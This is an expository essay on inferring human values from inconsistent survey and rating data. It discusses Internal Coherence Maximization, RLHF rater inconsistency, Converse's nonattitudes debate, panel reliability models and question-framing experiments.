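# Recovering human values from inconsistent opinions by searching for internal consistency

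## What it would mean to recover values from consistency

Recovering values from consistency is a way to tell an AI system what people value. An algorithm takes a list of questions, compares many possible sets of answers, and keeps the set whose answers are most consistent with one another. Nobody has to supply the right answers beforehand. The approach is appealing partly because simply asking people what they value produces contradictory answers.

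Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two public collections of such ratings. One person had scored the same exchange, a greeting and a chatbot's polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. Averaging the ratings does not simply remove the effect of such contradictions. In one of the collections, the less consistent raters also judged prompts to be less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

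If some of what people say is noise, the consistent part may be what they really think. The main method based on this idea is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that searches for the answers a language model can best predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM for tasks that people cannot judge reliably, and tested it largely on questions with right answers, such as whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) then applied it to moral judgements, and *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied it to opinion surveys.

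Mahbub and colleagues also make the boldest claim for the approach, that a specification of values gets its validity from "mutual consistency across the full set of value commitments". In the maths problems, coherence was only a clue to the right answer, because a solution to an equation is right or wrong however well it fits with other solutions. For values, Mahbub and colleagues treat coherence as part of what makes the answers right.

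### Labels, base models, consistency and coherence

A label is the answer that a person or an algorithm gives for an item. The item may be a factual claim about which cities get less rain than Boston, labeled "true" or "false", a survey question about whether the government should do more to reduce inequality, labeled "yes" or "no", or a pair of chatbot replies, labeled by which one is better. Unlike the claim about rainfall, the question about inequality can't be settled by looking up the answer.

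A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any training to behave as an assistant. Given a description of a voter and ten of that voter's answers, it can assign a probability to each possible answer to an eleventh question. ICM gets its labels from base models. Mahbub and colleagues prefer base models for questions about values, citing earlier research that found they reflect opinion in different countries better than chatbots do, possibly because the later training reduces differences between groups.

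A set of labels is consistent if it contains no contradiction. In a standard political example, Converse (1964) pointed out in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* that nobody can coherently want higher government spending, lower government revenue and a healthier budget balance all at once, although any two of the three are compatible.

Coherence asks for more than this. A set of labels is coherent when it contains no contradictions and, in addition, its members support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the difference with three statements about a robbery: John was at the scene (A), John owns a gun of the type the robber used (B), and John paid a large sum into the bank the next day (C). None of these follows logically from the other two. They still belong together, and the philosopher C. I. Lewis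 proposed in 1946 a way of saying why. Each statement is more probable given the rest than it would be alone:

P(A | B and C) > P(A), and likewise for B and for C.

Three unrelated facts about John's shoe size, birthplace and favourite soup would be just as consistent and hardly coherent at all.

Lewis's definition doesn't specify whose probabilities to use, and the choice matters a good deal for values. ICM uses the base model's probabilities, which come from text written by many people. An answer that would surprise most of those writers therefore tends to lower the coherence of a set, even if it doesn't contradict any other answer in the set.

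### Three kinds of inconsistency

People's opinions can be inconsistent over time, between wordings of the same question, and across issues. These inconsistencies have different causes, and one remedy may not suit them all.

Inconsistency over time means giving different answers to the same question on different occasions. Converse found this so common on some issues that the answers looked almost random. Such inconsistency is not a logical error. The person may have changed their mind, or may never have had a view.

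Inconsistency between wordings means giving different answers to the same question when its phrasing changes. Ghafouri and colleagues report a rater who gave one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100, and a differently phrased request for much the same help a score of 0. These scores contradict each other only if the two phrasings ask the same thing, which somebody has to judge. Software picked out seven pairs of similar prompts for the study, but on closer reading the researchers treated only three as equivalent. Changing the order in which people see the options raises the same issue, since it also changes the presentation without changing the substance.

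Inconsistency across issues, where a person's opinion on one subject does not fit their opinion on another, is the loosest of the three. Opinions rarely constrain each other as tightly as in the budget example. Converse argued that they fit together far more for social reasons than for logical ones, because people learn from parties and other groups which positions belong together. Someone who has not learned these groupings, or who has examined them and rejected some, will look inconsistent by this standard without having made any mistake.

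A search such as ICM gives each item exactly one label, so its output cannot show that a person said yes in March and no in May. It can take account of inconsistency between two wordings of a question only if both are listed as separate items. The search mostly works on how well a person's answers on different issues fit together, and inconsistency of this kind is the least likely to be an error.

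Checks of this sort also cannot reveal when raters interpret the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues note that if each sticks to their own reading, both can pass every test of consistency while answering different questions.

### Three things that "values" can mean

To judge whether a method has recovered someone's values, we need to know what counts as success. Research in this area uses at least three targets, often without distinguishing them.

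The most modest target is the answer a person would give if asked again. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, asked 1,052 adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and repeated the questions two weeks later. On 150 core questions, people matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Testing a method against this target is fairly simple because it only requires asking people again.

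A more ambitious target is the answer a person would endorse after reflection. The best-known account of such reflection is the method John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from considered judgements, meaning those they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They then look for general principles that account for these judgements, weigh the arguments for and against, and revise judgements and principles until the two agree. A principle affects the result only if the person accepts it, however elegant it is.

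Reflection can lead people to change answers they would otherwise repeat. Converse recounts an experiment in which McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without telling them that the parts were connected. When the students filled it in again a week later, their answers contained measurably fewer contradictions. Some students would count as unreliable because they changed their answers, but it seems at least as natural to say that they had been thinking about the questions.

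Mahbub and colleagues instead aim for the most common answer in a group. They describe a group to the model, such as Jordanians or Republicans, and count a label as correct if it matches that group's most common answer. Some of their questions have three options, so a label can count as correct even if nearly two thirds of the group chose other answers.

These targets differ in practice. In Park and colleagues' data, the sample's most common answer matched individuals' answers 59.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% for their own repeated answers. So in at least a fifth of cases, a person gave the same answer twice and it was not the most common one. Adding a person's party or country might narrow the gap, though perhaps not by much, since simulations that used only demographic facts about each participant reached 60.4%.

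This makes Mahbub and colleagues' appeal to reflective equilibrium rather awkward. They use it to justify counting coherent answers as valid, but then score those answers against what groups most often say. A high score is good evidence about the group's most common opinions, but little evidence about what any member would accept on reflection.

None of the three targets is uniquely correct. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes an AI system that follows a person's instructions from one that acts on the person's intentions, preferences or values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as things people construct out of their values, norms and reasons, which makes them useful evidence about values but a poor target in themselves. On that view, even a perfect prediction of someone's survey answers would not be enough to recover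 their values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problem of finding out what people want. A search for coherent answers might help with the second problem but not the first, which whoever runs the search has to settle beforehand.

### Relabelling and repair

Consider an invented survey respondent, Ruth. An interviewer asks her five questions on two occasions and two further questions once each.

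| Question | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government spend more on health? | Yes | Yes |
| Should taxes be higher? | No | No |
| Should the government cut immigration? | Yes | No |
| Do you favour or oppose this trade treaty? (an obscure one) | Favour | Oppose |
| Do you support abortion rights? | Yes | Yes |
| Should the government spend more on "welfare"? | No | (asked once) |
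| Should the government spend more on "assistance to the poor"? | Yes | (asked once) |

We can get a consistent set of labels in two ways. Repair changes as few of Ruth's twelve answers as possible. Relabelling infers answers from a model without using hers.

Economists can measure how much repair a person's choices need with the Houtman–Maks index, which dates from 1985. The index is the largest share of the choices that one consistent set of preferences could explain. In the example in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), a score of 0.941 means that 94.1% of the choices fit together, so a repair would set aside the other 5.9%. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) applies the index to survey design, where a single ideal position, or "peak", must explain the answers. The index suits surveys because it only counts answers, whereas some rival measures shrink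 a shopper's budget towards a fixed point, which has no obvious equivalent in a questionnaire.

Computing the index can be slow. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) proves that finding the largest set of survey answers with a common peak is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This hardly matters for Ruth's twelve answers, because a computer can try all 4,096 subsets.

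Ties are more troublesome, because when two answers clash, dropping either one restores consistency, and counting the dropped answers gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher ran into this problem in 1973 when he asked what to believe when evidence conflicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his procedure first finds every consistent subset of the evidence that would become inconsistent if any more of the evidence were added. It then picks the most plausible of these subsets, a judgement that has to rest on something other than consistency.

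ICM as published is a relabelling method. It starts by giving random labels to a handful of items, typically eight, then adds and revises labels using the base model's predictions and some simple rules against contradiction. To apply it to Ruth, a researcher would supply the seven questions and perhaps a description of her, such as her nationality or party, but not her answers. A neighbour who fitted the same description but had given the opposite answer to every question would therefore get the same labels, apart from differences due to chance.

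Wen and colleagues showed this limitation with a deliberately impossible task. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked ICM to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing, because a base model's general idea of a good poem gives no hint of that person's taste. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues therefore say that the algorithm does not remove the need for human input.

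Mahbub and colleagues tried an intermediate design for countries where ICM had done badly. They fixed the correct labels for a few questions on which the model was least certain, then ran the search again to fill in the rest. The search can't change the fixed labels, as in a cautious repair, but all the other labels still come from the model.

Even if ICM started from Ruth's own answers instead of random ones, it could end up with very different answers, because the score it maximises contains no penalty for departing from hers. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately when every starting label was wrong, since later steps of the search can overwrite a bad start. This is a strength with factual questions, but it means the search could also overwrite what Ruth said. Turning ICM into a method of repair would require adding a penalty for departing from her answers, and somebody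 would have to decide how much each answer should weigh against the model's expectations.

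## Asking again to separate opinions from noise

Ruth, the invented respondent, changed her answers on immigration and on the trade treaty. If she changed her mind, a repair should keep the later answer. If she slipped once, it should keep the answer she would usually give. If she has no view, there is no opinion to keep. ICM would label both questions in all three cases. Survey researchers have tried since the 1960s to tell these cases apart, mainly by asking people the same questions again.

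In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions at intervals, in rounds called waves. A panel can show both that support for a policy stayed at 55% and whether the same people made up the 55%. An ordinary poll can show only the first, because it draws new people each time. But as Zaller and Feldman (1992) note, two waves are not enough to separate a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. A third wave helps because people who have really changed their minds should stick to the new answer.

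### Converse's panel

Converse used a panel of Americans whom the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The interviewers told people that they did not expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, and let them say they had none.

Even so, on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing coins. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, reports correlations of .3 to .5 between answers given two years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones.

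Party loyalty was much steadier than any opinion on policy. Answers about school desegregation and job guarantees for the unemployed were fairly steady, while answers about foreign aid were less so. Converse concluded that opinions become less stable as the subject gets further from everyday life. The least stable answers were about whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business, which was also the most ideological question in the set.

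Changes of mind don't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. Overall support for each policy barely moved, so if many people had switched to one side, almost as many must have switched to the other. Also, if opinions drift gradually, answers four years apart should match less well than answers two years apart. A correlation of .4 over each two-year interval would shrink to .4 × .4 = .16 over four years. But Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted those of 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did.

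Converse's explanation is the "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion on any given issue and always give it, everyone else answers at random, and nobody really changes their mind. The random answers are nonattitudes, which people give because an interviewer is waiting for a reply.

A third wave of interviews can test the model. Suppose 40 of 100 people have fixed opinions, evenly divided between the two sides, and the other 60 answer by tossing a coin. Between the first two interviews, about 30 of the coin tossers will switch sides and 30 will repeat their answer by chance. Everyone who switched is a coin tosser, so their second answers should not predict their third. The other 70 people include the 40 with fixed opinions, so their second answers should predict their third fairly well. For the power and housing question, where the overall correlation was .24, Converse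 calculated that the correlation should be .00 among those who had switched and .47 among the rest. The actual figures were .004 and .49.

The other questions fitted less well. Converse gives .07 and .35 as an example of the size of the gap, which he attributes to a small "third force" of people who had really changed their minds.

If the model is right, most people have no opinion on most issues. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing, and that no issue in the panel engaged a clear majority. The people with real opinions also varied by issue. One person might care about race but be indifferent to foreign aid, and another the reverse.

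Someone whose opinions match no party's package might still have a well-organised outlook of their own. Converse argued that if this were common, people's answers would at least be stable, and they were not. This is a fair argument about the public as a whole, but it does not rule out a minority with stable and unusual views, who could easily disappear in an average.

### What three interviews cannot show

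The close fit on power and housing is weaker evidence than it seems that most people had no opinion, because a very different account fits just as well.

Suppose that all 100 people have a fixed opinion, but each gives the wrong answer about 18% of the time, through carelessness or because the wording confuses them. About 30 of them switch sides between the first two interviews. A person switches when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, and it is equally likely to be the first or the second. The second answer of a person who switched therefore carries no information about their real opinion and can't be used to predict their third. Among these people, the correlation between the second and third answers is zero, as it is for coin tossers. Of the 70 who did not switch, about 55 give the same answer a third time. The number is also 55 in the black-and-white example, where it consists of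 40 opinion holders and 15 coin tossers who happened to give the same answer three times.

So the test gives good evidence that few people had really changed their minds about power and housing, since people who had would have kept giving their new answers. But it cannot distinguish people who have no opinion from people who have one and report it badly.

Converse saw part of this difficulty. In a note, he considers whether respondents who seemed to answer at random might have understood the question but been torn exactly 50–50. He dismisses this as absurd, because the question would have had to leave one group certain and everybody else in perfect conflict. He adds that people between these extremes are "simply not necessary to account for the data", which is true, although the data do not rule them out either.

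### Blaming the questions

In the first major reply, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose (1974) considered whether people had opinions but reported them inconsistently. They reanalysed the same panel and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. They treated each answer as a sample of the answers a person might have given, much as a poll samples a population. A person's attitude could then stay the same while their answers varied with mood, circumstances and the wording of the question.

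Pierce and Rose also showed that people's answers were less evenly divided among the options than pure chance would suggest. Converse replied that random answers can still favor some options, just as a biased coin favors one side. Smith objects to Pierce and Rose's argument for a different reason. If we assume that people have a stable attitude and treat all variation in their answers as fluctuation around it, no amount of variation could count as evidence that they have no attitude.

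In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much of the variation came from vague questions and answer categories. By these estimates, nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's panel came from the questions. This mattered to Achen, who wrote that without meaningful opinions among voters "democratic theory loses its starting point".

Erikson (1979), in *The SRC Panel Data and Mass Political Attitudes*, reached a similar result with a family of methods whose logic is easy to follow. They rest on the idea of reliability, the share of the variation in answers that comes from latent attitudes and not from random error. Call the correlation between people's latent attitudes at two waves their stability. If reliability is the same at every wave, then:

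- correlation 1956–58 = reliability × stability 1956–58
- correlation 1958–60 = reliability × stability 1958–60
- correlation 1956–60 = reliability × stability 1956–58 × stability 1958–60

Reliability equals the product of the two-year correlations divided by the four-year correlation, because the stabilities cancel. If all three correlations are .4, reliability is .4 × .4 / .4 = .4. Stability must then be 1, which means attitudes did not change and all the inconsistency is noise. If the four-year correlation were .16 instead, reliability would be 1 and all the inconsistency would come from real change.

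Erikson used a variant that allows reliability to differ between waves, and estimated that latent attitudes on policy correlated at .84 over the four years. If the same rate continued, the correlation would fall to .25 over thirty-two years, so attitudes could still change over a lifetime.

Long argues in a conference paper on measuring media use that the type of model behind these corrections can overstate stability. It assumes that a person's true position at each wave depends only on their position at the wave before. People who leave a long-held view and later return to it break this assumption, and the model counts some of their real movement as error.

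A more basic problem is that the correction works the same way whether or not people have opinions. The mixture of 40 opinion holders and 60 coin tossers also produces three correlations of .4. From these, the formula gives a reliability of .4 and perfectly stable attitudes, although 60 of the 100 people have no attitude.

Achen and Erikson also compared different kinds of people. If the noise came from nonattitudes, politically informed people should have less of it, whereas badly written questions should affect everyone about equally. Achen found only slight differences between respondents. Erikson's estimates of error were, if anything, a little higher for politically sophisticated people. Smith analyzed the panel similarly and reached essentially the same conclusion.

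This was the best evidence that the questions were to blame, though three answers are very few for judging how error-prone a particular person is. Achen acknowledged that this would hide part of any link between proneness to error and knowledge, but he thought the link was too weak for that to matter.

Erikson also tested the black-and-white model by measuring how strongly answers to different questions were associated. Random answers to one question should not be associated with answers to another. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 is the maximum, the average was .60 among people who answered consistently and .29 among those who had switched sides. Erikson rejected the strict model because .29 is too high for random answers.

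Smith was less persuaded. Some of those who switched had really changed their minds, as Converse had allowed for on every question except power and housing. But on power and housing, which Converse had chosen as the best test, people who switched sides did behave much more like coin tossers. Smith found that the association between their answers on that question and their answers on other domestic issues was only .09 in 1956 and .13 in 1958, compared with .45 and .41 for consistent people.

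By this point the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Erikson left open a milder version of Converse's view, in which people answer steadily on the issues that interest them and poorly on the rest. Converse had some evidence for this, since respondents who raised a subject themselves in the open-ended parts of their interviews were much steadier on the related policy questions, almost as steady as people were about their party loyalty. Smith also reports that in later telephone panels by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, people who considered an issue important gave more consistent answers about it. Perhaps researchers had found so little difference between informed and uninformed people because they had measured interest in politics generally rather than interest in the particular issue.

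### Averaging many questions

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) tried to reduce noise by averaging a person's answers to many questions on the same subject, sometimes more than twenty, into a single scale. Random errors on different questions should partly cancel out, while a real attitude should affect all the answers. The scales were far more stable over time than the separate answers. The correlations for people with high and low general political knowledge differed by only about .15. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder concluded that stable opinions were widespread, at least on broad areas of policy.

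The increase in stability is real, but it does not show how many people have opinions. Suppose first that everyone has one. Each answer has a variance of 1, of which r comes from a lasting attitude and 1 − r from random error. Averaging k questions leaves the attitude's contribution at r and reduces the error's to (1 − r)/k. Only the attitude carries over to the next wave, so the correlation of the scale with itself over time is

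r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Now suppose that only a share r of people have opinions. Score each answer as +1 or −1, and let these people always take the same side on every question, half of them +1 and half −1. Everybody else answers each question at random. An opinion holder's average is always +1 or −1, which makes its square 1. A random answerer's average is usually near zero, and its expected square is 1/k. The variance of the scale across all the people is therefore r + (1 − r)/k. Random answers do not carry over to the next wave, so the covariance between the waves is r, and the correlation is

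r / (r + (1 − r)/k).

Both accounts give the same formula. With r = .4 and ten questions, the correlation is .4 / (.4 + .06) = .87, whether everybody has an opinion or 60 people in 100 have no opinion about anything. It is high in the second case because people far from the middle of the scale influence it most, and random answerers bunch near the middle, where they barely affect it.

Averaging doesn't raise the correlation if each issue has its own separate public, as Converse believed. Suppose that on each question a different 40% of people have fixed opinions, and that the side someone takes on one question doesn't predict their side on another. The scale's correlation then stays at .4, however many questions it includes. So a correlation that rises with averaging shows that some people's answers to different questions are related and persist over time. It doesn't show whether these people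 are a majority.

Real scales fall between the two patterns. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) divided respondents to an American panel of 1992–96 into fifths by general political knowledge. They used a 25-question economic scale that Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder had used before. The correlation rose from .49 for a single question to .86 for all 25 in the most knowledgeable fifth, and from .22 to .52 in the least knowledgeable.

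The formula predicts .96 for the most knowledgeable fifth and .88 for the least. Both groups fell below these values, so the questions were not simply 25 measures of one unchanging attitude. The gap was much larger for the least knowledgeable. Averaging their answers did not produce a stable economic outlook, whatever those answers contained besides error in reading the questions.

### Knowing what goes with what

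General knowledge may still be the wrong thing to compare. Someone can know who the vice-president is without knowing which party wants higher taxes on the rich. Freeder and colleagues looked instead at whether people knew "what goes with what", Converse's phrase for which political positions belong together.

Some surveys had asked people to place themselves and the candidates or parties on the same policy scales. Freeder and colleagues counted someone as knowing the positions on an issue if they placed the more liberal candidate or party to the liberal side of the other in both waves. Requiring two correct answers removed many lucky guesses. They then compared people's scores on a scale of four economic questions. In a 1972–76 American panel, for example, these covered taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities.

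| Issues placed correctly | Correlation over time, 1972–76 | Share of people, 1972–76 | Average correlation, six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .36 | 35% | .34 |
| 1 | .55 | 25% | .44 |
| 2 | .54 | 13% | .52 |
| 3 | .79 | 20% | .67 |
| 4 | .88 | 8% | .82 |

General political knowledge made little difference in the 1972–76 panel, where the correlation was .57 in the bottom fifth and .67 in the top. Sorting the same people by what they knew of the candidates' positions produced a much larger gap. This may explain why Achen and Erikson found so little difference when they compared people by broader measures of sophistication. The gap appears in all six comparisons, though they are not fully independent because three come from one British panel of the 1990s.

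Adding questions to the scale hardly helped people who had placed the candidates wrongly every time, although it helped the others. If the first group had held stable attitudes measured with ordinary error, averaging over more questions should have helped them too.

Freeder and colleagues also compared each respondent's answers on different issues, which guards against the possibility that knowledgeable people are just more careful with surveys. A typical respondent was about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue where they knew the parties' positions than of one where they didn't. Age, attentiveness and general interest in politics can't explain this difference, because they are the same for both issues.

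On most issues, people who knew where the parties stood but disagreed with their own party still gave unstable answers. The exceptions were "easy" issues such as abortion and marijuana, on which people can form a view without much guidance. After allowing for this, Freeder and colleagues lowered their estimate of the share of Americans with stable opinions on a typical policy issue from 25–50% to 20–40%.

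The second step is less convincing than the first, because many people who appear to disagree with their party in one survey will have given an answer that doesn't match their opinion. Imagine that 80% of a party's supporters share its view on an issue, that all of them have fixed opinions, and that everyone gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. In the first wave, 32% will appear to disagree with the party, and half of these really agree with it. Only half of the apparent dissenters will disagree again in the second wave, the same proportion as if they had answered at random. Among those who appeared to agree, 76% will do so again. Such errors could explain some of the instability that Freeder and colleagues found among dissenters, so the lower estimate of 20 to 40% may be too low. This objection does not apply to the much larger gap between people who know the positions and people who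 do not.

A defender of Achen might reply that knowing the parties' positions helps people understand the question. Somebody who has never followed the argument about guaranteed jobs may interpret the question differently each time, in which case the wording is at least partly at fault. This seems right, but it makes the original dispute harder to state. As Converse pointed out, reliability depends on who is answering as well as on the question, because the same question can produce very reliable answers in one group and unreliable ones in another.

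Freeder and colleagues do not try to settle why people who know the parties' positions give more stable answers. Some people choose a party because they care about an issue, while others adopt whatever their party says, and both would give stable answers. Someone who kept only the stable answers to remove noise would therefore keep a disproportionate number that match a party's programme. These answers are also the easiest for a language model to predict once it knows the person's party, so high accuracy on the stable answers would partly reflect how they were selected.

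### Telling the accounts apart

Three repetitions of the same question could not distinguish the two accounts from earlier in this section, but more repetitions would. In both accounts, 100 people are asked the same question, and any two of a person's answers correlate at .4. In the first, everyone has an opinion and misreports it about 18% of the time. In the second, 40 people have fixed opinions and 60 answer by tossing a coin. The table shows how many people would give the same answer every time under each account.

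| Number of interviews | Everyone has an opinion | 40 have opinions, 60 answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 47.5 |
| 5 | 36 | 44 |
| 10 | 13 | 40 |

The accounts' predictions begin to differ at the fourth interview, and by the tenth they are easy to tell apart. Among people whose answers vary, those who have an opinion and sometimes misreport it would typically split their ten answers eight to two, while coin tossers would split theirs closer to five to five.

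Political scientists have rarely had ten waves of interviews, but some have had four. *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability* (Hill and Kriesi, 2001) added a third group, people who really change their minds, to Converse's two, and estimated the size of each. According to Freeder and colleagues, this work on four-wave panels favoured Converse's account over measurement error. But the two accounts differ little after four interviews in the simple example, so some of that conclusion must depend on the details of the statistical model.

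A project to recover the values of particular people could repeat its questions more often than a national survey does. If the interval is too short, people may remember their earlier answers, and if it is too long, they may really have changed their minds. Freeder and colleagues found that answers were more stable in the two panels with the shortest gaps, one of them under four months, and thought the short gaps were the likely reason.

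How much we can learn from Ruth's answers depends on which account is true. She said yes to health spending twice. If 40% of people have fixed opinions on the issue and the rest answer at random, the chance that she is one of the 40% is 40/70, or 57%. A third yes would raise this to 73%, and five in a row would raise it to 91%. If instead everyone has an opinion and misreports it 18% of the time, a single answer matches the person's opinion 82% of the time, and the majority of three answers matches it 91% of the time.

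Ruth has given one yes and one no on immigration, and whether it is worth asking her again depends on which account is right. If everyone has an opinion, a third answer breaks the tie and will be right about 82% of the time. If some people answer at random and nobody changes their mind, her two answers already show that she has no opinion, and a third would be as random as the first two. Asking her where the parties stand on immigration would give some indication of which account applies to her, but not a conclusive one, since a person can hold a firm view on immigration without following party politics.

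It would also help to let respondents say that they are undecided. Researchers have often treated "undecided" and "no opinion" as the same answer, but Smith found that different sorts of people give them. Among those who took no side on power and housing in 1958, 29% of the undecided were very interested in politics, compared with 16% of those with no opinion, and 23% had been to college, compared with 4.3%. An undecided person may have strong but conflicting values, and a method that assigns them a side or discards their answer as noise misrepresents those values.

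Even ten identical answers would not prove that Ruth has a view about the trade treaty. Smith describes a survey in Cincinnati in which a third of people took a position on a law that the researchers had made up. In a similar study of the Monetary Control Act, an obscure but real bill about bank regulation, many people seem to have guessed from the name that it would fight inflation, and supported it for that reason. Because such guesses are not random, people would probably repeat them if asked again. Ruth might support the treaty at every interview because she likes the sound of "trade", and only a change in the wording would reveal this.

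## Changing the wording to see what an answer depends on

Researchers usually measure how much an answer depends on a question's wording by using a split sample. They divide people into two halves at random, ask each half the question in a different wording, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a large difference between the halves must come from the wording.

When people answer two wordings of a question differently, the implication depends on what the researchers changed. In equivalence framing, both versions give the same facts, as when one doctor quotes a survival rate of 90% and another a death rate of 10%. People who answer these versions differently seem to be contradicting themselves. In emphasis framing, each version stresses a different aspect of the issue, such as a hate group's right to free speech or the danger its rally might pose to the public. People whose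 answers change in this case may care about both aspects.

### Describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

The most famous equivalence experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred the certain option. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% preferred the certain option.

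Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by how people value gains and losses. Each extra life saved feels worth a little less than the one before, and each extra death feels a little less terrible. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of an outcome grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 24.5 / 3 = 8.2, so the certain option looks better. But losing 400 people feels like a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

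Each student saw only one version, so we can't tell which students would have contradicted themselves, but we can work out a minimum number. If the two groups were alike, 72 students in 100 would choose the certain option under the first wording, and at most 22 of those would choose it again under the second. At least 50 in 100 would therefore switch. The number could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

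Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for a replication project called Many Labs. The effect appeared in most of the samples and was about half as large as in the original.

People can sometimes see how to fix an inconsistency of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions at once. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% of the students chose, amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. When 86 other students saw the two combinations written out, all of them chose the better one.

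Writing out the disease problem in full doesn't help in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman think that people would like their preferences not to depend on the wording, but that in cases like this it is not obvious which preference to give up. Giving up either one would restore consistency. In the gambles, one combination was better by a standard that every student already accepted, so it was clear which preference to give up.

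### Stressing a different side of the issue

Political questions rarely come in versions as closely matched as these. Since the 1980s, the General Social Survey has asked some respondents whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same about "assistance to the poor". In the early rounds, no more than about a quarter said the country spent too little on welfare, while over 60% said it spent too little on assistance to the poor. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 35 people in 100 would have given different answers to the two questions.

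Ruth is one of these people, but the two phrases may not mean the same thing to her. "Welfare" may make her think of particular cash payments, whereas "assistance to the poor" could include clinics, school meals and job training. If she thinks the cash payments are badly run and wants more clinics, both her answers are right. If she just dislikes the word, she would probably support the same payments if somebody described them without it. An interviewer could find out which by asking her about a specific programme.

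Emphasis does not always have so large an effect. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) varied the frames of questions in four issue areas, and support changed in two of them. He also compared framed questions with stripped-down versions of the same questions. He found only modest signs that a frame steadies people's answers, as it might by giving everyone the same thing to think about.

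Outside experiments, people usually hear more than one side. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how this affects opinion in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then gave other participants different mixtures of these arguments about, for example, a plan to limit a city's growth. One strong argument for the plan was that it would protect open space, and one against it was that it would make housing more expensive. Strong arguments moved opinion when people heard only one side, but people who heard equally strong arguments from both sides had about the same average opinion as people who heard none. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it against a strong one.

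*Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner (2022), combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had a medium-sized effect on attitudes and a negligible effect on behaviour, and the effects were considerably weaker when frames competed. So an experiment that presents only one frame probably exaggerates how easily opinions move in ordinary life. But a survey question resembles such an experiment, because it usually comes in only one wording and nobody presents the other side.

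Presenting both sides would remove one obvious source of bias, but it isn't enough to make the answer trustworthy. Chong and Druckman measured the strength of an argument by how persuasive people found it, which isn't the same as how good it is. Two arguments can also cancel out on average while shifting individuals' opinions in opposite directions.

### Opinions on a law that does not exist

People can respond to a question's wording even when the thing it asks about doesn't exist. In their Cincinnati survey, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked whether the government should repeal the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", an invented law, and a third of people took a position. When the interviewers explicitly offered the option of having no opinion, the proportion fell to about one in ten.

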